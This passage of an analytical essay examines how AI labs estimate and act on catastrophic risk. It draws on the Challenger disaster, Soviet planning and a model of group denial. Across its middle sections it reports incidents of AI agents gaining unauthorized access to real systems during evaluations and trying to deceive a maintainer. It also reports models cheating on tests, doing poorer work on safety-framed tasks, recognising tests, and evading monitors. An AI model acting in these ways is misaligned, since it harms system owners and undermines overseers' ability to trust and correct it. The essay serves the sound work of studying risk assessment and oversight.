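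Rank and access don't guarantee that analysts have all the relevant evidence. In 1984, the American analysts at the center of the intelligence system had secret sources but didn't know about the flights that might have frightened Moscow, although a few officials elsewhere in the same government did. Similarly, a junior person at a lab may have evidence that everyone assumes the leadership already has.

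### Dissent that leaders can hear

The open argument inside the labs is evidence against the Soviet comparison. Gordievsky had to pass his honest account of RYAN to a foreign power to reach people who would act on it, and British intelligence had to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union in 1985. By contrast, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told a journalist that their executives were out of touch, and the companies responded with statements. A chief executive who receives a reassuring figure of 4.25% from three managers can also read a far more worrying account in the news.

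A news story is a cruder warning than a good internal report because it can't give executives the test results or the probability behind the worry, and a company's spokespeople may treat it as a publicity problem. Most of Mills's sources also spoke anonymously, so at least some of them presumably thought that openly criticizing their employer would hurt them.

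## Safety by default in risk assessments

The employees who spoke to Axios disagreed with their companies' official estimates. Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, and it has rated that risk "very low" or, since August 2026, "low". These ratings depend partly on test results and partly on what the assessors assume where they have no results.

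### Who has to prove what

Brundage criticized OpenAI's choice between asking for proof of danger and asking for proof of safety. This choice matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a lab's old model misbehaved in 1% of tests, and its new one misbehaves in 3 tests out of 100. A model with the old rate would misbehave in at least 3 of 100 tests about 8% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the staff haven't shown that the new model is worse. But the new model's true rate could be as high as 7.6%, so they haven't shown that it is equally safe either. From the same results, one team could correctly report "no significant increase in misbehavior" and another "we cannot rule out a sevenfold increase".

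Executives can choose between these standards by comparing costs:

hold the model back if: probability of harm > cost of delay ÷ cost of the harm

If an accident would do a hundred times as much harm as the delay, a company should wait at any risk above 1%, even if the evidence falls far short of proving danger. But this rule only works if staff estimate the probability honestly, and they can bias it by filling gaps in the evidence with the standard's default assumption.

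In one small example, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in the survey of 16 employees it used to judge Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found this when it reviewed the risk report that relied on the survey. METR also judged the quality of the report's argument separately from the size of the risk. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research. The lack of reports is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, since many people were using the model and would have had reason to speak up.

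Aviation regulators put a number on the risk they will accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the American limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They found that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. A risk rating of "low" could mean 1 in 50 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, and without a number nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

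### What a clean test record proves

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the tests catch only a share d of the failures that occur, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of tests.

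| Share of failures the tests catch | Upper bound after 10,000 clean tests | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| Half | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| One in ten | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One in a hundred | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But the formula assumes the tests are independent, and 10,000 slight variations on a hundred scenarios may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests. The share d is also hard to estimate, because testers don't know about the failures they missed. They can plant some failures and count how many their tests find, but real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

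These bounds don't cover conditions that differ from the tests. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner had already worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. With AI, testing can itself change the conditions, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. METR (2026) doubted for this reason that Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough. If a model misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it, d would be zero and even a million clean tests would give no bound.

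Nobody could demonstrate aviation's limit by testing alone either, because it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also work out how each part could fail and combine the probabilities. Kroll and colleagues warn that analysts often assume each part is unlikely to fail, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, then multiply these assumed probabilities and ignore the tiny risk that results.

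### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose one.

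The safe return of all 24 earlier shuttle flights was almost no evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100% under the managers' estimate and 79% under the engineers', a ratio of less than 1.3 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

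The safe shuttle flights did more harm by lowering the standard of proof. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttles kept returning safely, so managers came to accept the damage, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance". In one case gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the ring was not supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant the engineers did not fully understand the joint.

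The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the commission investigating the accident that they had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when such meetings normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold.

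Better evidence was available than the managers used. The managers looked at the seven flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear link to temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. This was a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, though it didn't prove that the launch would end in disaster.

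### What the labs expected before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during other evaluations.

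Anthropic had partly anticipated these incidents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. In another assessment from before July, Anthropic reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", along with rare attempts to hide them. It still rated the risk very low, though higher than before. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It noted that earlier system cards had described both alignment problems.

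So the staff knew about the tendency, but there seems to be no published forecast of how often it would appear or whether it would reach real systems. Outsiders were also worried about agents running out of control inside the labs, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial assessment of that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in still took OpenAI's officials by surprise, and on August 18 the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

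The incidents count against an assumption behind the "very low" rating, that the company would notice if its models misbehaved. They don't refute the rating itself, because Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe and none occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access. A first search found three incidents. That search missed a further set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident there, about seven months after it happened.

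Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

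Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents favored the assumption that its model was safe by default. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's list of complaints, one of which concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected Claude to the internet. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems but not why it attacked them. The company later retreated from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

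Another possible excuse was that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. The UK institute reported a similar result in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), where telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. These experiments are a good defense against doctrine because each could have supported the company's excuse but instead weakened it.

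### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next risk report covered the models it had on July 15, 2026, including Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and concludes that the company was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence. That distinction is too sharp, because a company that learns it overlooked something for months has new evidence about how much it overlooks.

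Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides misalignment into three kinds: kinds that the company already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each it considers:

risk = probability of the misalignment × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards would miss

The formula is true by definition, so its result depends on the estimates. The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. When staff look for plotting and find none, that is good evidence that there is none if the claim is right, but very little evidence if it is wrong. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one is wrong.

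As a hypothetical example, suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being true, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.59%, almost six times the risk if the claim is true. About 85% of that overall risk comes from the 10% chance that the claim is false. A lab in this position would learn more from testing the claim than from refining the rest of its argument.

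Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to do serious harm, and that staff would catch at least one. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they have about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all fall in the same blind spot, monitors could miss every one. Mowshowitz cites the 141,000 overlooked transcripts as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. They are a good reason to worry about shared blind spots, but they came from an outside partner's evaluations, so they don't directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its own systems.

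The argument also relies heavily on past success. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives "Prior expectations", based partly on experience with earlier models, as its first claim about sabotage and puts the alignment tests second. The August report again uses earlier models as evidence. Bayes' rule allows this, but a weaker model's good behavior is poor evidence about a stronger one that has more ways to cause harm, whereas NASA at least had 24 flights of the same kind of vehicle.

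The report also concentrates on eight ways that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or escaping onto outside computers, and claims that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that Anthropic's list focuses on deliberate harm, while most of the damage in OpenAI's case was a side effect of agents pursuing their task. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. An analyst can put a probability on a pathway only once someone has thought of it, so a list of eight tends to leave the unimagined ones with a probability of zero.

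Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough to make these criticisms possible. It lists reasons its models' covert abilities might be stronger than it believes, and it includes Claude's critical review of the assessment. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but came away slightly more positive about the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

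### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

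This last doubt matters most for forecasting because, if Anthropic's methods would have produced a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating is not evidence about the risk, even if it is correct. METR's agreement doesn't validate the method, because METR reached the same answer for a different reason.

METR's reason also won't hold for long, because it depends on the model being unable to do much damage, and each more capable model weakens that argument. If a model were safe because it was well aligned, its successor may be safe too, provided the training still worked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after Anthropic had given METR much more access, suggests that the argument was already weakening. METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe through automated research,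 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model could be good at research without being good at evading oversight. Still, a reader who took October's "low" as a forecast for 2027 would be relying on limits in capability that Anthropic is working to remove.

### Does alignment training work?

There is good evidence that training can make models behave better, even in situations unlike the training. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved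 the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a lab that looked only at the test score would have thought this narrow training had succeeded.

Comparisons between companies also show that misbehavior is not a fixed property of advanced AI. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

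| Model | Company | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | over 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | almost certain |

The last column holds only if every task is as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, which everyday work probably isn't. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, which is also one of the most capable models available. These results count against the view that greater ability must bring worse behavior, and just as much against safety by default, since several companies have released models that cheat in a large share of runs.

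A good score on cheating doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, did poorer work when a task was framed as safety research. A similar problem arises in the UK institute's replays, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, and the attack rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

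Some of Anthropic's own researchers are less optimistic about its training. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as well as its behavior, so they may notice failures that behavioral tests miss. His statement doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who also found one kind of training that generalized badly. Together, they suggest that some methods carry over to new situations, many don't, and nobody can yet predict which will. An analyst estimating the risk of a new model should therefore give its alignment training some credit, but much less than its scores on familiar tests suggest.

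### Low risk now and high risk later

Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report in which Anthropic called the risk from its 2025 models very low. According to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026), he judges current models to be low-risk but has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Those estimates are compatible if the risk is growing quickly. If the yearly chance of extinction doubled each year and added up to about 10% over ten years, it would be about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, in the first year and about 5% in the tenth. A risk report limited to current models could then be accurate and still leave out nearly all of the danger. Anthropic states that its misalignment rating covers only present models, although it considers whether they could corrupt later ones.

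Amodei has sounded calmer than Hubinger. According to a critic in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He and Hubinger may disagree, or Amodei may have had 10% in mind and not thought it very high. Anthropic could find out by asking both for the probability of the same event over the same period. It could then publish the range of its staff's estimates alongside the official one-word rating, which doesn't show how much they disagree.

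### When the doctrine is danger

People can be just as attached to the belief that AI is dangerous. Nate Soares (So8res) co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who shares that conviction may treat every failure as proof of danger and every clean test as proof that the model is hiding something. Someone who does this has stopped learning from tests, as has a manager who explains away every failure.

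A clean result on even a weak test should be slightly reassuring. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test would catch only one dangerous model in ten but would never wrongly flag a safe one. A clean result should lower the estimate to 47%. Ten clean results should lower it to 26% if a dangerous model that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. The analyst could reasonably argue that the same skill at deception would defeat all ten tests, and so stay close to 47%. But the estimate shouldn't rise unless a deceptive model would look better on the tests than an honest one, in which case a few ordinary failures should be reassuring.

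Vivid stories can also inflate estimates. A scenario in which an AI deceives its monitors, copies itself, earns money, recruits helpers and attacks may sound convincing because each step follows from the last. But if each step has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 8% chance. There may be many other routes to disaster, so the total risk could be higher, but forecasters should not give any single story more weight than its own probability.

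Carpenter and colleagues suggest having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate their probabilities and costs. The American government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this would correct complacency by adding dangers nobody had considered, and temper pessimism by limiting the weight given to implausible stories. The groups should be separate because people who have spent months developing a scenario are poor judges of how likely it is.

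A lab that overestimates risk may needlessly delay useful medicines or software, and executives who hear that every model is dangerous may ignore the warning that matters. Kroll and colleagues complain instead that fear of hypothetical AI catastrophes draws attention away from ordinary causes of accidents, such as rushed work, weak controls and a culture of "no bad news". They go too far in rejecting all questions about future AI, since the models' conduct in July was a new kind of problem. But Anthropic could have fixed a badly configured internet connection, an ordinary fault, without settling any argument about superintelligence.

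Outside evaluators might also lean towards finding danger, because their work matters more if the risk is real. METR seems to have mostly resisted this. In each of three reviews between May and November 2026, it found serious faults in Anthropic's evidence or doubted that the company had interpreted its own warning signs correctly, but still agreed that the risk from the models under review was low or very low.

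## When a forecast changes a decision

A risk estimate may not change what an organization does, even if everyone believes it. Someone with authority has to hear it and have an alternative that looks better once they accept it. During the Soviet Union's last two decades, its leaders heard plenty of bad news about the economy and mostly carried on as before.

### The 1979 report on the Soviet economy

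On December 11, 1979, senior officials sent the Soviet government a secret report on the state of the economy. Those who signed it included Nikolai Baibakov, Gosplan's chairman, and Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist and deputy premier who ran the State Committee for Science and Technology. Pikhoya (2016), a historian and former head of Russia's state archives, summarizes the report in *An Analysis on the Socialist Economy for the Collapse of the USSR*. Labor productivity growth had slowed from 6.8% in the late 1960s to 3.8% in the late 1970s. More than 50 million people, half of all workers in material production, still did mainly manual work. The officials found it hard to name any group of goods for which supply met demand, and they warned of inflation.

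The officials proposed raising the charge for extra living space five- or sixfold, cutting housing subsidies, and letting more people work in small crafts and workshops. Oil, the country's main export, was then selling for almost $40 a barrel, so they were warning of trouble while money was still coming in.

According to Pikhoya, the Politburo held fruitless discussions and the government issued decrees it had no real means of carrying out. He thinks the leaders feared giving up their way of running the economy more than they feared the economic problems themselves. Kirillin left the government six weeks after the report, but the report alone may not explain his departure, since Baibakov had also signed it and kept his job.

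Gennady Zoteyev, a former Gosplan official, recalls in The Moscow Times' *Economic Crash No One Saw Coming* that he helped draft a report that Baibakov presented to the Politburo in the late 1970s. Leonid Brezhnev thought Baibakov was exaggerating and, as Zoteyev remembers it, told him to take the manuscript away "so that I never have to see it again". This may or may not have been the report that Kirillin signed.

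The evidence is too thin to show why the 1979 warning failed. Pikhoya says the report still deserves its own study, and his summary doesn't establish which leaders read it or what they privately believed. Some of its ideas also survived. In November 1986 the government legalized many kinds of individual work, after Gosplan had counted only 60,000 craftspeople nationwide. Pikhoya doesn't trace that law to the report, and by then falling oil prices had given the leaders another reason to act.

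### Six thousand pages for Gosplan

Historians know more about the Comprehensive Program of Scientific and Technical Progress, at least up to the point when its forecasters handed it over. *The lost experience of forecasting and strategic planning of science and technology development* (Semenov, 2026) describes how the Academy of Sciences and Kirillin's old committee prepared four editions, covering 1976–1990, 1981–2000, 1986–2005 and 1991–2010. About 3,000 scientists and specialists from hundreds of organizations contributed to the last edition, which filled some 60 volumes and 6,000 pages. The contributors forecast individual technologies, combined the results into one forecast, and then drew up programs for the most important problems.

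On paper, the Program had the influence a forecaster would want. A decree of July 1979 made it the first stage of long-term planning. The forecasters had to deliver it to Gosplan at least two years before the next five-year plan began and update it every five years.

In the last edition, forecasters expected the Soviet Union to spend the years until 1996 or 2000 learning to use less labor, material and energy. Electronics, computers, new materials and biotechnology would then form the core of the economy by 2010. This was a good forecast of which technologies would matter. In the introductory volume, dated 1988, the forecasters described two paths for the country, one favoring investment and the other living standards, and wrote that there was practically no realistic alternative to the second. They had considered different policies for the Soviet state, but not its collapse three years later.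 According to The Moscow Times, Gosplan's economists also expected the system to keep going until 2000, the last year for which they made forecasts.

The authorities marked the Program "for official use only". Semenov writes that this kept it from a million researchers, a million engineers and most managers, and thinks the restriction largely wasted the work. A factory manager without access would have struggled to prepare for the technologies it forecast.

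It is unclear what Gosplan did with the Program. Semenov admires the way forecasts entered government planning and believes that officials wanted them, but he admits that no published account covers what happened after the forecasters delivered their work. His praise therefore rests on the Program's official status, not on any decision he can trace to it. Western researchers concluded that the Program did not modernize the economy. One of them, Joseph Berliner, had already argued in 1976 that Soviet engineers and researchers had too little incentive to innovate, a problem that better forecasts could not have fixed.

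The leadership also had the numbers in the Communist Party's economic program up to 2000, which Gosplan was preparing in the mid-1980s. The program had labor productivity growing by 150%. Gosplan estimated that American workers were then 2.5 times as productive as Soviet ones. Soviet productivity had to grow by exactly 150% to reach that level, so the forecast seems to have been set to match the gap. It also assumed that American productivity would not grow.

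Kushnirsky considered most Soviet planners well qualified and thought people were too quick to blame them. In his view, when a system's principles don't work, a wise planner can't be expected to do much better than a foolish one. If he was right, Gosplan could have read and believed all 6,000 pages and still been unable to do much.

### How a believed forecast can change nothing

AI companies are freer to act than Gosplan's planners were, but they have a problem of their own. The simple rule for weighing a delay against an accident assumes that waiting would prevent the harm. If a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway, the rule becomes:

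hold the model back if: probability of harm × share of the harm that waiting would prevent > cost of delay ÷ cost of the harm

Suppose again that an accident would cost a hundred times as much as the delay.

| Share of the harm that waiting would prevent | Wait if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One tenth | 10% |
| One fiftieth | 50% |
| Less than one hundredth | Never |

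A chief executive who accepts the race doctrine might think that waiting would prevent a fiftieth of the harm. If the lab's analysts raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 40%, the executive can believe the new estimate and still go ahead, without anyone having suppressed the warning. The decision depends much more on the share of the harm that waiting would prevent than on the risk, and a lab that spends months estimating the risk may only have guessed that share.

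The share of a danger that one lab can remove by waiting also depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless company, so a lab's caution achieves little once a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards. But each lab adds its own risk of accidents. If two companies' agents can each escape control, holding one back removes that source of danger whatever the other company does. An executive who applies the misuse argument to accidents will underestimate what waiting can achieve.

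### Bénabou's model of denial

For an executive who can't prevent a disaster by stopping, the forecast is both frightening and useless. Bénabou shows why people in that position may stop believing the forecast at all. Each person in his model decides whether to put effort into a shared project, and later receives:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Each person chooses an effort of either 1 or 0. The project's value, θ, is high after good news and low after bad news, and α is the weight of a person's own choice in the outcome. People feel hope or dread about the payoff they expect, and s measures how much those feelings matter to them. Everyone sees the same news, and if it is bad, each person can either accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on in a better mood.

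In an example with five equally important AI labs, "effort" means racing ahead, and θ is +10 if advanced AI turns out to be manageable and −10 if it doesn't. Each lab's share of the outcome, α, is 0.2. A lab that accepts bad news and stops can expect a payoff of 0 if the other four also stop, but −8 if they keep going. The other labs' denial therefore makes the truth more painful, and a lab that stops alone avoids only its own small part of the damage. It can avoid the dread, however, by deciding that the news isn't so bad. Denial then spreads, which Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

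The effect reverses if θ stays positive after bad news. When colleagues are too hopeful about a product that will still be useful, their extra work benefits everyone. Their optimism makes the truth easier for others to accept, so denial by some people reduces denial by the rest.

Bénabou also works out when a group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. This is possible, for some values of s, if:

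(1 − q) × (θ after good news − θ after bad news) < (1 − α) × (−θ after bad news)

Here q is the probability people assigned to good news beforehand. For the five labs, the left side is 20 × (1 − q) and the right side is 8, so the condition holds whenever q is above 60%. The most vulnerable group is one that starts out optimistic and whose members all have the same outcome.

The table shows which values of s allow each outcome, using his formulas with q at 90% and an effort cost of 0.5. It leaves out discounting and any cost of self-deception.

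| Number of labs sharing the outcome | Everyone can stay realistic if s is at most | Everyone can stay in denial if s is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

When s is 0.3, a lab whose fate depends only on its own choice accepts the evidence, and so do two labs that share a fate. Five labs with the same evidence and feelings all end up in denial. When s is 0.2, the five could end up either realistic or in denial. A single lab stays realistic at higher values of s because it can avoid the whole loss by stopping.

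The numbers are invented, but Bénabou cites evidence that people do reason this way. In experiments on IQ and attractiveness, people adjusted their beliefs less after bad news about themselves than after good news. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely. Mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were also more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a home at the peak. They seem to have believed their own forecasts, so bonuses alone don't explain the mistake.

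An AI company could fail as the banks did, by describing a disaster accurately and then rating it improbable. But flat denial does not describe labs well when their leaders talk about catastrophe in public. The model also leaves out the gains from winning. A lab may benefit when its rivals stop, which gives it a selfish reason to continue even if it sees the risk clearly.

From outside, a lab in denial looks much like one that has calculated that stopping alone is pointless, but the two should react differently to a joint limit that everyone could enforce. The calculating lab should want the limit because its own restraint would then prevent a larger share of the harm, while the lab in denial would see no need for it. Pachocki has proposed industry-wide limits, and Anthropic wants the industry to slow down together. Both positions suggest calculation more than denial, though a lab gives up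 little by supporting a limit that may never take effect.

Bénabou adds that when managers affect workers more than workers affect managers, realism or denial tends to spread downwards. He also explains that groups protect dissent in advance, through free-speech guarantees or whistleblower rules, because they know they may all prefer to ignore bad news when it arrives.

### Promises made before the news arrives

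A capability threshold is a promise of this kind. The lab decides how it will respond to a dangerous ability while the ability is still hypothetical, so that competition and excitement about a new model don't influence the decision. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on promises to strengthen safeguards at a given capability threshold before they were certain a model had reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later OpenAI took the same approach to biological risk with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer.

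The companies also changed their promises as their models approached the thresholds. Eight days before announcing the protections for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Greenblatt criticized the company for weakening the requirement just before it took effect.

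OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are a reasonable response to the problem that a terrorist needs only one careless company. Critics feared that the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else, and that if several labs adopted such a clause, each relaxation could justify the next. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, complained separately that the company was quietly reducing its commitments, because the new framework no longer required tests of some customized versions of its models.

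Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further. Under earlier versions of its policy, the company would not train or release a more dangerous model unless it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing alone. The third version dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Anthropic promised to delay development only if it both led the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

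Anthropic gave several reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* ("Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge," February 2026) that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR said in the same article that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

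### Telling learning from retreat

A company should be able to change a bad rule, and the people who wrote the first thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that didn't exist yet. One way to judge a revision is to ask which part of the decision rule has changed. If new evidence shows that a model is less dangerous than people feared, the probability of harm has fallen. If a safeguard turns out to be harder to build than expected, the promise has become harder to keep. If rivals are catching up, waiting while they continue would prevent less harm.

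Anthropic's main reasons for the 2026 revision concerned cost, rivals and measurement. None of them made catastrophe less likely, and unclear tests could easily hide a higher risk. The revision may still have been the right decision, but the looser policy is not evidence that Anthropic's models had become safer.

The timing of a rule change is also informative. A company has less to gain from relaxing a rule long before it applies than from relaxing it a week before a release. One badly timed change can be a coincidence, but a pattern is harder to excuse. If revisions were equally likely to be stricter or looser, five in a row would all be looser only about 3% of the time. But early promises may have been too strict, and then an honest company would also loosen most of them. It could show that they were too strict by publishing what the old rule would have required for each new model and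 why it now thinks that would have been a mistake.

It also matters whether the new rule could still stop anything. Anthropic's remaining promise makes sense because a leader's delay prevents more harm than a follower's. But if three labs are level, each can honestly say it isn't in the lead, so the promise lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's managers also decide whether both conditions apply, and METR has doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk.

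### OpenAI's 20%

Some promises fail without anyone revising them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade, and admitted that nobody knew how to control it. Its leaders knew of this forecast, since they published it themselves. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

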